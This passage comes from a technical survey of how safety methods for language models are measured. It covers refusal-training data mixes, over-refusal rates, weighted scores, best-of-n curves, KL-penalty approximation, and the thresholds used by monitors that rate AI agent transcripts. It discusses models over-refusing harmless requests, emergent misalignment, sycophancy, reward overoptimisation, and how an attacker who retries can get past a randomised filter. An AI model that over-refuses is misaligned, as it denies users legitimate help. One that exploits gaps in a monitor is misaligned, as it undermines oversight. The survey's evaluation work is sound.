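| WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Using eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data made Qwen3.5-9B safer but increased over-refusal, while on Llama it made little difference to either measure. More WildJailbreak data improved both measures on both models, although Qwen's safety gain was tiny. The amount of data therefore acts as a simple strength parameter only when all the added examples teach refusal. If some teach the model what not to refuse, adding data can shift the curve.

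### A winner that stayed ahead at every size

Varying the amount of safety data doesn't always change which method wins. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared three ways of writing the refusals in the training data:

- a statement only, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request"
- a rationale only, which explains what is wrong with the request but has no refusing phrase
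- the statement followed by the rationale

They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on general instructions plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. Their summary score was F1, which here combines the share of harmless prompts that the model answers with the share of its answers that went to harmless prompts. Rationales alone had the best F1 on every model with every number of safety examples, so a study that tested only one of the four numbers would have identified the same best method.

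The order of the other two was less stable. In three of the four models, statements alone beat the combination at 256 examples but lost to it at 2,048. The winner's lead also changed a lot, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show. The figures are the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
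|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

With statements alone, going from 256 to 2,048 examples cut compliance with harmful requests by only one or two percentage points on each of two benchmarks, and the model stopped answering more than half of the harmless prompts it had answered before. With rationales alone, compliance on one of those benchmarks, MaliciousInstruct, fell from 6% to 0%, and the model answered about as many harmless prompts as before. Kim and Kim suggest that repeating a stock refusal phrase across the training data teaches the model to react to surface features such as the word "kill".

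Models trained on rationales alone sometimes complied with more harmful requests than the other versions. With 512 examples, Mistral 7B trained this way complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 2% and 3% for the other two. Rationales alone still gave a higher F1 score because their advantage on harmless prompts was much larger.

### Mixing in harmless requests

Li and colleagues first varied the safety data alone, then added harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, paired with helpful answers. They trained a model on each of 15 mixes. Each cell of the table gives the unsafe rate, then the over-refusal rate.

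| Safety examples | 600 harmless | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90%, 3.2% | 1.95%, 2.0% | 1.55%, 2.2% | 1.60%, 1.2% | 1.50%, 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1.45%, 4.0% | 1.45%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 1.4% | 1.20%, 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 1.15%, 5.0% | 1.10%, 2.4% | 1.10%, 4.2% | 1.10%, 2.0% | 1.05%, 1.6% |

With 1,200 safety examples, adding 1,200 harmless ones cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% and raised the unsafe rate only slightly, from 0.85% to 1.10%, or five more unsafe responses per 2,000 prompts.

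Three mixes are on the Pareto frontier: 1,000 safety examples with 1,400 harmless ones, 1,200 with 1,200, and 1,400 with 1,400. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 of each because performance had levelled off by then, the dataset was fairly small and its two halves were equal. The choice is reasonable, but the data don't show that it is better than the other two. With 1,400 of each, the model gave one fewer unsafe answer and refused one more harmless prompt than with 1,200 of each.

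The grid is also a poor guide to the final model's error rates. Li and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, then trained on the chosen mix at 10⁻⁵ for their main comparison. The mix that gave 1.4% over-refusal in the grid averaged 27.7% on five public benchmarks. The grid's harmless test prompts were probably easier because they were generated by the same process as the harmless training examples.

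*Safety for Whom?* shows a much larger loss of safety from adding harmless examples. After four passes, its refusal-only run, described earlier, had 74% over-refusal on XSTest and almost no unsafe answers on three general benchmarks. The next table compares mixes after twelve passes, averaged over two random seeds for the trained models. The training targeted harmful political requests, so safety on the general benchmarks is a side benefit.

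| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 26.3% | 2% |
| 40,401 refusals | 84% | 0.2% | 70% |
| 32,405 refusals and 4,954 harmless prompts, answered by the model itself | 76% | 20.6% | 3% |
| 32,405 refusals and 9,986 harmless prompts, about half of them political | 75% | 19.0% | 9% |

In the third row, harmless prompts make up only 13% of the data. Over-refusal is almost as low as in the untrained model, but most of the general safety gain is gone. This mix would succeed for a developer who wants only to block political manipulation, but not for one who wants broad safety. The refusal sets differ somewhat between rows, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole change.

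The choice of over-refusal test matters as well. *Safety for Whom?* also describes pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for facts and the other for propaganda. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to one mix cut refusals of the factual prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, while refusals of the propaganda prompts fell only from 90.6% to 87.8%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, so a strength curve based on that test would have shown no benefit from the added data.

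### A scan that rose again at the end

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports an uncontrolled series of data mixes and a controlled scan. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and was built for Brazilian Portuguese. With the second version of the safety data, in which general instructions made up 11% of the mix, the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. The third version raised the share of general instructions to about half, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell to 23.5%. The fourth kept that share but nearly doubled the number of harmless requests with helpful answers, including more about people in crisis, and the rate fell to 11.8%. Because the versions changed more than one ingredient, the series doesn't isolate how much each contributed.

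For the scan, Menezes and colleagues trained six models on the same number of refusals (1,539) and helpful answers (280), varying the share of general data in the mix from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The models with shares up to 30% refused every harmful test prompt, while those at 40%, 50% and 60% refused 93.8%, 87.5% and 93.8% of them. The second version can't be placed directly on this curve beside the 10% run because it had only 145 helpful answers.

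The rise at the end is weak evidence of a real turning point. Over-refusal rose from two of the 34 harmless prompts to four, and Menezes and colleagues trained only one model per mix. The fourth version had almost the same mix as the 50% run but refused four harmless prompts instead of two, a difference as large as the supposed rise. The harmful set had only 16 prompts, and results from 40% to 60% varied by a single prompt each way.

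The scan also changed the amount of training. With the other ingredients fixed, a 10% share requires about 200 general examples and a 60% share about 2,700, so the last run had more than twice as much data as the first. The large initial fall in over-refusal is convincing, but it could come from the changed proportions, the extra general training, or both.

Menezes and colleagues later tested the fourth version on 184 harmless prompts and measured 9.2% over-refusal, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8% to 14.3%. Even a test of that size could barely distinguish the scan's results at 50% and 60%.

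As in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, training statistics predicted behaviour poorly. In an earlier attempt with DPO, the model separated refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly during training but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

### More passes over the data

More epochs do not always strengthen refusal. Lu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together during training. In several runs in *Safety for Whom?*, however, later epochs reduced over-refusal and increased unsafe answers, so longer training on those mixes partly undid the safety training. Epoch count is therefore an unreliable measure of strength unless the developer checks both outcomes at each saved checkpoint.

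In comparisons of three mixes at matched epochs, changing only the random seed moved over-refusal on XSTest by up to 8 percentage points and the general unsafe rate by up to 2.3 points. A difference of a few points between two epochs may therefore be chance, but the jump from 2% to 74% is far too large to be explained that way.

### Fixing one ratio

Many papers test only one mix of general and safety data. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful, with answers that help with the safe reading of the request and warn about the unsafe one. They fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from their dataset, a 90:10 ratio taken from earlier work. They then compared these models with ones trained on general data alone.

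This design provides fairly strong support for the claim that the new data helps. With one of the two sources of general data, the mix did at least as well as the baseline on all eight measures of ability, safety and over-refusal for both of the largest models. On Llama 3 8B, the share of acceptable responses to a hard set of harmless prompts rose from 45% to 65%. The scoring favored the mix somewhat, because it counted cautious partial answers as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the new dataset teaches models to answer that way.

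Results from a single fixed ratio don't show whether 5% or 20% would have worked better, and they don't support ranking the dataset against one that works best at a different ratio.

### Averaging safety and over-refusal into one score

Some papers combine safety and over-refusal into one weighted score, much as Kramár and colleagues did with classifier errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, use

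score = w · (attack success rate) + (1 − w) · (over-refusal rate)

where lower is better. At w = 0.5, one percentage point of attack success counts as much as one point of over-refusal. At w = 0.9, it counts as much as nine. They report results at 0.5 and recommend 0.7 to 0.9 for high-risk uses such as healthcare.

The table shows their results for Mistral 7B under three weights. Their own method trains less heavily on harmful examples that resemble harmless ones. The other four methods are earlier defences, including NPO, the unlearning method from the earlier comparisons.

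| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.8 | Score, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 12.2% | 21.0% | **16.6** | **13.9** | 13.1 |
| XB | 11.0% | 27.4% | 19.2 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| CB | 9.3% | 37.5% | 23.4 | 14.9 | 12.1 |
| NPO | 5.3% | 68.3% | 36.8 | 17.9 | **11.6** |
| RB | 4.0% | 81.1% | 42.5 | 19.4 | 11.7 |

At equal weights, their method wins easily and NPO scores worse than the unmodified model, which gets 29.8. At w = 0.9, NPO wins and their method comes last of the five. As w rises from 0.84 to 0.91, the top-scoring method changes from theirs to XB, then CB, then NPO and finally RB. None of the five dominates another, so the differences in ranking come entirely from the weight. Two developers who both follow the advice for high-risk uses could therefore choose different methods from the same results.

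F1 scores have the same problem, but with no visible weight to adjust. Li and colleagues rank datasets by an F1 that treats safety and over-refusal symmetrically. On Llama, their 2,400-example mix scores 82.3 and the full TRIDENT-Edge set scores 67.0. But the model trained on the full set gives fewer unsafe answers (2.0% against 4.4%), so the full set would score better under the weighted average at any w above about 0.90.

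### Making better use of a little safety data

Training on safety examples is only one way to use them. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for teaching a model a narrow skill without harming its behaviour elsewhere, given only a small set of well-behaved answers. They tested several of the methods at a range of strengths and plotted task performance against general alignment.

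In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The experiment treated giving bad medical advice as the "skill" and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to try to confine it to medicine.

Simply mixing those examples into the training data didn't help and slightly worsened general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the task less well. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the well-behaved examples and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers improved this trade-off the most. Training longer with the KL penalty improved it further. Results varied little between runs. A separate group had also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data.

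The ranking was different in a second experiment. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which, whenever the user proposed an answer, it was correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. The corrective examples showed an assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities.

Gradient projection, which removes from each training update the part that would affect the corrective examples, gave the best result here. The KL penalty was promising but did less well. Gradient projection has no obvious strength parameter, so it appears as a single point among the other methods' curves. The confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method. The subject of the corrective data also mattered. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with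 wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems.

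## How is a strength curve measured, and how are two curves compared?

Comparing two strength curves fairly requires equal tuning effort and the same test data for both methods. Even then, the curves may cross, and noise affects every point. A single score for a whole curve also depends on the weight given to each strength.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the strength parameter and its range. Include zero strength, where the method changes nothing: n = 1 for best-of-n, a steering coefficient of 0, or a threshold that no score reaches. This point shows how much over-refusal or lost accuracy the model had to begin with. At the other end, continue until the side effects are plainly unacceptable or the benefit has stopped growing. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, as it was for most methods in the GEMMU unlearning search, extend the range.
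2. Fix the measures of benefit and side effects before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to keep the measure on which a favoured method wins.
3. Give every method the same tuning effort for its other settings, such as the learning rate or the layer, counted in configurations tried or in compute.
4. Repeat each point with several random seeds if it involves training or sampling, and report the spread.
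5. Choose settings on one part of the data and report results on another. Keep related items together, so that ten attempts at one task all fall on the same side of the split.
6. Test every method on the same prompts, and publish the counts behind each point.

A sweep of the KL penalty coefficient λ should include λ = 0 and a value large enough to keep the model close to the reference policy.

### What another point costs

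| Strength parameter | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Almost nothing, if the scores are on file |
| n in best-of-n | Almost nothing, up to the number of answers already sampled and scored |
| Steering coefficient | New answers and new benchmark runs, but no training |
| KL penalty weight, amount of refusal training | A new training run, plus the tests |

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. A monitor is a model that reads an AI agent's work as it proceeds and rates how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. Each monitor scored every transcript to the end instead of stopping at its first alarm, so the researchers could later apply any threshold or false-alarm limit to the saved scores.

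Stored scores also make a broken run easier to notice. Under its default settings, the monitor model Qwen3.6 27B used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.967 with reasoning off. The number of distinct scores had dropped from 303 to 10, which anyone could have noticed without knowing which transcripts were harmful.

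Training runs take far more compute. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, each run on a 1-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours. In *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), training the image generator SDXL at one penalty weight took about 336 GPU-hours. Comparing two methods at six strengths, with three seeds each, takes 36 runs, which would be about 720 GPU-hours at the first rate and 12,100 at the second.

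### Every n from one batch of answers

It is wasteful to plot best-of-n by drawing n fresh answers for each value of n and looking up the gold reward of the one selected, because each batch yields one noisy estimate for a single n. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a better method. Gao and colleagues used this method in their study of overoptimisation, as did Coste and colleagues, and *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it standard practice.

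The researcher draws N answers to a prompt once and sorts them by proxy reward, lowest first. Now imagine picking n of the N at random. Best-of-n delivers the i-th answer if the pick includes it and the other n − 1 answers all rank below it. That happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible picks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of gold reward at n is therefore a weighted sum over the sorted answers:

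R_n = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gold_i, for i from n to N

Suppose N = 4 and the sorted answers have gold scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

| n | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.6 | Weight on 0.3 | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

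All four points on the curve come from the same four answers. The curve peaks at n = 2 and then falls because the answer with the highest proxy reward has a low gold score.

The estimate is right on average for every n, but it gets noisier as n approaches N. At n = N it depends on a single answer per prompt, so researchers need many prompts or an N well above the largest n they care about. The points on the curve are also computed from the same answers, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and a smooth curve can still be inaccurate.

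Every answer needs a gold score, so the number of scores needed is the number of prompts times N. With 500 prompts and N = 64, human raters would have to score 32,000 answers. *WebGPT* instead used a second reward model, trained on separate data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but according to the paper, they would probably be too high at large n, because selection would overoptimise the second model too.

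### Cheaper curves for trained models

Researchers can avoid some training runs by approximating the models they would have trained at other strengths. (For the ideal model, they can even estimate the frontier from the reference policy's own answers, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did.)

The simplest approximation is to save checkpoints during one run and treat them as increasing strengths. Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping supports this for gold reward in their setup, but not for proxy reward. Learning-rate schedules cause another mismatch, because if the rate falls steadily to the end of training, the run is still taking fairly large steps at its halfway checkpoint, whereas a run planned to be half as long would have finished with tiny ones. In refusal training, later checkpoints may not even be stronger, as some runs in *Safety for Whom?* showed.

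Another option is to interpolate between the weights of the original and trained models, as Wang and colleagues did to equalise retention in unlearning. The blended model takes no longer to run than either of the two, but it isn't the same as a model trained at a lower strength. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that blending weights worked, but not as well as blending the two models' outputs.

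Blending outputs is their main proposal, and it follows from the formula for the ideal model, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), up to a constant. Raising this factor to the power w gives exp(wr/λ), which is the factor for a penalty of λ/w. So, up to a constant,

π_{λ/w}(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^w

One trained model and the reference policy therefore determine the ideal model at every other penalty. The formula gives the reference policy at w = 0 and the trained model at w = 1. Above 1, it extrapolates to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. Computing the constant requires summing over all possible answers, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. Both models compute raw scores for the next token, and the system samples from the combination w · h_trained + (1 − w) · h_ref.

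A small invented example shows an error in the token-by-token version. A reference policy opens with A or B equally often. After A, two endings are equally likely, and after B there is only one. The factors exp(r/λ) are 3 and 1 for the two answers that start with A, and 2 for the answer that starts with B. The ideal model at λ still opens with A half the time, because the factors after A average 2, and it gives the best answer, the one with factor 3, with probability 37.5%. Halving the penalty squares the factors to 9, 1 and 4, which should raise the best answer's probability to 50%, but the token-by-token blend reaches only 45%. The reference policy and the ideal model at λ both open with A half the time, so their blend does too, although a weaker penalty should make A more likely because it can lead to the best answer.

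Trained models are not ideal either, and extrapolation multiplies the errors left by training. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that imitated models agreed well with retrained ones on summarisation. They trained a model at λ = 0.1, used w from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and then trained models at those penalties. A large language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, including above w = 1, and the original penalty proved too strong in both sets of results. In other tests, answers started to lose coherence at high w. At w = 10, a chat model ran words together. At w = 5, a model trained to rewrite arguments without adding anything copied them word for word, with stray characters in between.

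Manujith and colleagues adapted the method to image generators and compared it with models trained at six penalties. The table shows their results when they started from the model trained at λ = 2,000. PickScore is a model's estimate of how much people would like an image.

| Penalty weight λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, approximated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
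| 2,000 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

The reported interpolation errors average below 0.5% of the mean score, but they are large relative to the differences between the retrained scores, which vary by less than 2% across the whole sweep. At λ = 500, the approximation is off by 0.003 on a curve that spans only 0.004. It correctly shows a lower score there than at λ = 2,000, but puts the difference at 0.0070 instead of 0.0040. From 2,000 upwards the errors are at most 0.0003, but the true curve is almost flat there, so the approximation can't show which of those penalties is best.

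Since interpolation is more reliable than extrapolation, it makes sense to train the one model at the weakest penalty of interest and interpolate from there to stronger ones. The approximation got worse with distance, so a second trained model at another penalty is a useful check. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising penalties, then retraining only at those. Retraining also avoids running two models at once, which doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) removes that overhead by training a single model to reproduce the blend, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to build the adjustment into one model.

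### Comparing two curves

A method is better overall if it outperforms the other at every level of side effects. If the curves cross, the crossing point is the useful result, because the better method changes there. Noise makes both conclusions uncertain. With ten independent 95% confidence intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value, so a claim about a whole curve needs a wider band than a claim about one point. Side effects are also measured with error, so each point is uncertain along both axes.

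Testing both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose each method refuses 10% of 500 harmless prompts. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the methods disagree on only 20 of the prompts, accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points.

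A deployed system can reach points between two measured settings by choosing one of them at random for each request. Over many requests, its average rates fall on the straight line between the two points. The settings can belong to different methods. In the invented comparison at the start, method B answers 22% of harmful requests at 1% over-refusal and 16% at 3%, while method A answers 15% at 3%. Using B at 1% for half of all requests and A at 3% for the other half gives 2% over-refusal and 18.5% of harmful requests answered, compared with 19% for an even split between B's own two settings.

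Randomising between thresholds helps most when a classifier gives few distinct scores. Pramod and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a monitor that gave whole-number scores. In one arrangement, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. They allowed at most 10% of harmless transcripts to be flagged, so they had to use the threshold of 10, which caught 55% of the harmful transcripts. Applying the threshold of 9 to a random 73% of transcripts and 10 to the rest would have flagged 10% of the harmless transcripts and caught at least as many harmful ones.

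An attacker who can retry succeeds against a randomised filter much more often than the average for a single attempt. Suppose an attack always fails at the strict setting and always works at the lax one, and the system picks between them with equal probability on each attempt. One attempt succeeds half the time, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A fixed filter that stops half of all attacks would block a failed attack again on every retry. Making the random choice once per account would slow the attacker down unless they can open more accounts.

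### Reducing a curve to one number

A matched comparison gives one number per method but leaves out the rest of the curve, unless researchers repeat it at several levels, as Raj did with accuracy budgets.

The area under a curve includes operating points that nobody would choose, so comparing areas can favor the curve that is worse at the point actually used. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) gives an example with a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Changing the probe's training objective to focus on false-alarm rates of 10% or less lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, however, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar objective aimed at 5% false alarms reduced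 detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The statistician David Hand made a more basic criticism in 2009. The right threshold depends on how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, so one reasonable summary is a classifier's average loss over a range of possible values for that ratio. Hand showed that the area under the ROC curve can be read as such an average, but that the weight on each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. Ranking two classifiers by area is then like assuming that a missed attack matters more with one classifier than with the other, when its seriousness depends on the application. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the inconsistency arises only if users always pick the best threshold for their ratio, and that the area has a consistent meaning without that assumption. The reply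 does little to answer Hand's criticism for safety filters, because developers do choose thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is.

Hypervolume is a similar summary that works with any number of measures. It is the size of the region that a method's points dominate, up to a reference point set at the worst result worth counting. The choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. In the invented comparison, the reference point is first set at 20% over-refusal and 30% of harmful requests answered. Using all four points per method, A has a hypervolume of 339 squared percentage points and B has 302. Lowering the reference point's over-refusal rate to 5% gives A 30 and B 44.

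Hypervolume also favours whichever method is measured at more settings, because an extra setting can enlarge the region but never shrink it. Noise strengthens this effect because the frontier includes lucky results and leaves out unlucky ones. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the one that scores best will look about 3 points better than it is, on average.

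### Thresholds picked on the test data

Choosing a threshold on the same data used for the results can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on the measure. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on recall and interval credit, with false alarms limited to 10%. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags at any point. Interval credit counts only transcripts where the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal.

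The main results use the best threshold for each measure, chosen on the test data. The threshold was then set on a random tenth of the harmless transcripts and tested on the rest, over 500 random splits. For attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, recall hardly changed. Interval credit was lower by 0.12 on average, and by up to 0.23 for some monitors. The table shows five monitors based on Gemma 4.

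| What the monitor rates | Interval credit, threshold picked on test data | Interval credit, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 0.495 | 0.359 |
| The agent's latest action, given the full history | 0.433 | 0.260 |
| The chance of a harmful goal, given requests, tool results and the agent's actions | 0.342 | 0.313 |
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.334 | 0.327 |
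| The intent behind all the tasks so far | 0.166 | 0.035 |

The monitor that sees only the latest message moves from fourth place to second. Recall barely changes because lowering a threshold never reduces it, so the best choice is always the lowest threshold the false-alarm limit allows. Interval credit can rise or fall as the threshold drops, because a lower threshold may trigger the first flag too early, and a search on the test data finds the threshold where the credit peaks.

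Part of the 0.12 gap comes from the rule for setting the threshold beforehand, which used only harmless transcripts and wasn't tuned for interval credit. A rule tuned for interval credit on separate harmful transcripts might recover some of the loss, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone.

Confidence intervals should also account for the choice of threshold. Pramod and colleagues resampled their transcripts 2,000 times and chose the threshold again each time. For the monitor that sees only the latest message, 12% of the resamples had no usable threshold within the 10% limit, so the lower end of its interval for recall was zero. An interval calculated at a fixed threshold would not have reflected the chance of finding no usable threshold.

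### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A low false-alarm rate in a small sample proves little. The strictest threshold that a sample can suggest is its highest harmless score, with an alarm only for scores above it. If such a threshold really had a false-alarm rate above α, all m harmless cases would have had to score below the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, a developer therefore needs

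(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false-alarm rate, Xueping Gao calculates that this requires 59 independent harmless cases. With 58, the probability is still 5.1%. A 10% rate requires 29 cases, a 1% rate requires 299, and the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports for its production filter would require about 6,000. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold set by the highest harmless score may catch very few attacks. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 372, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for a 5% limit.

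The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. The alarm rate must also be calculated per unit that matters to users, such as a task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task involves ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Gao's guarantee also assumes that later cases resemble the sample. In a test on agents exposed to planted instructions, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%. The threshold produced false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of this many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, which suggests that the test cases differed in kind from the sample. Another setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for even a 10% limit, and Gao reported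 no threshold.

### Noise between training runs

Training the same model with different seeds gives different results, and a sweep with only one run per strength mixes that variation into the curve. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the plot of reward against KL divergence goes up and down as the penalty changes, whereas an ideal model's would only rise. The paper attributes this irregularity and most of the difference between its two algorithms to training noise. It also says there was too little compute for many repeat runs.

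With gold reward on the vertical axis, dips like these would be hard to tell from overoptimisation. Repeating runs at each strength can separate the two, but it takes many runs. If runs at the same strength vary with standard deviation σ, the difference between two points with k runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/k), so a true difference of one σ is twice its standard error only when k reaches 8. Another option is to spread the same number of runs over many strengths and fit a smooth curve, as Gao and colleagues did for gold reward. Every run then helps estimate the whole curve, but the estimate will be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong.

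The same paper used GPT-4o mini to compare answers from the two algorithms at each penalty weight. The new algorithm won more often at every weight on both datasets. Each comparison used 32 prompts, so the 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is about 17 percentage points, and each comparison alone is weak evidence. The agreement across weights is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because every comparison used the same 32 prompts.

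## When is a single operating point the right thing to report?

A single operating point is the right thing to report when the claim is about one particular system, such as a product about to launch. Developers should fix that point before the final tests and report its side effects as well as its benefit. One point per method is not enough to rank methods, and it does little to help someone choose a setting.

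### Objections to routine curves

Users and attackers interact only with the deployed system. Knowing how a filter would behave at a threshold nobody uses doesn't protect anyone, so arguably all the testing effort should go into the setting in use.

That argument works for a product with one fixed setting, but many products have several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model with a default refusal boundary, a stricter boundary for accounts that seem risky, and looser access, called Daybreak Blue, for approved security work. On tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, the model completed 2.4% under default access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Settings also change after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model, so tests of the launch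 setting no longer describe what Fable 5 users get.

A stronger objection is that thorough red-teaming takes far too much time or computation to repeat at every point on a curve. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to break a system's safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming on their final filter alone. Testing twenty thresholds that thoroughly would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. One part of the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation used by the model under attack.

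This objection holds for live attacks. Attackers adapt to the filter they face, so a proper test at another threshold needs a new round of attacks. But developers can replay recorded attacks at other thresholds with almost no extra work, as they can with harmless conversations. Replays probably make those thresholds look safer than they are, because nobody has designed attacks against them. Developers can still use them to draw a rough curve around the one setting they tested in depth, provided they say which points come from replays.

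It would also be unreasonable to demand a full curve from a company that trains a frontier model once and can't train it again at six levels of refusal training. Smaller models and the approximations in the previous section can suggest the curve's shape, though they prove little about the large model. Developers can still vary thresholds and system prompts after training. Even for a single trained model, reporting both benefit and side effects lets readers check whether it is no worse than its predecessor on either measure and better on at least one.

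Real systems also have many settings that interact. A chatbot may combine refusal training, a system prompt, two classifiers and restrictions on individual accounts. If each of these five settings has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. A curve that varies one setting and fixes the other four covers only ten of them, and its shape may change when a developer adjusts any of the four.

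Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much one such setting can matter. It reports results for each model on the API without a system prompt and on the claude.ai website with one. These tests did not include the production classifiers.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
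|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than the other three models. On claude.ai, it nearly tied with Fable 5 for the fewest harmful answers and had the lowest over-refusal, so it beat Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures. The system prompt may have differed between models, so the models themselves may not fully explain the change in ranking.

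The table supports the objection, since a classifier curve measured without the system prompt would describe a different system from the one on claude.ai. It also shows the risk of relying on a single setting, because a reader who saw only the API results would rank Fable 5.1 last for safety. A curve that varies one setting is still useful if the fixed settings match the deployed system and the developers state them.

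Another worry is that curves give authors too much freedom. After seeing twenty results, they can emphasize the most flattering one, even though they didn't commit to it in advance and it may be the best only by chance.

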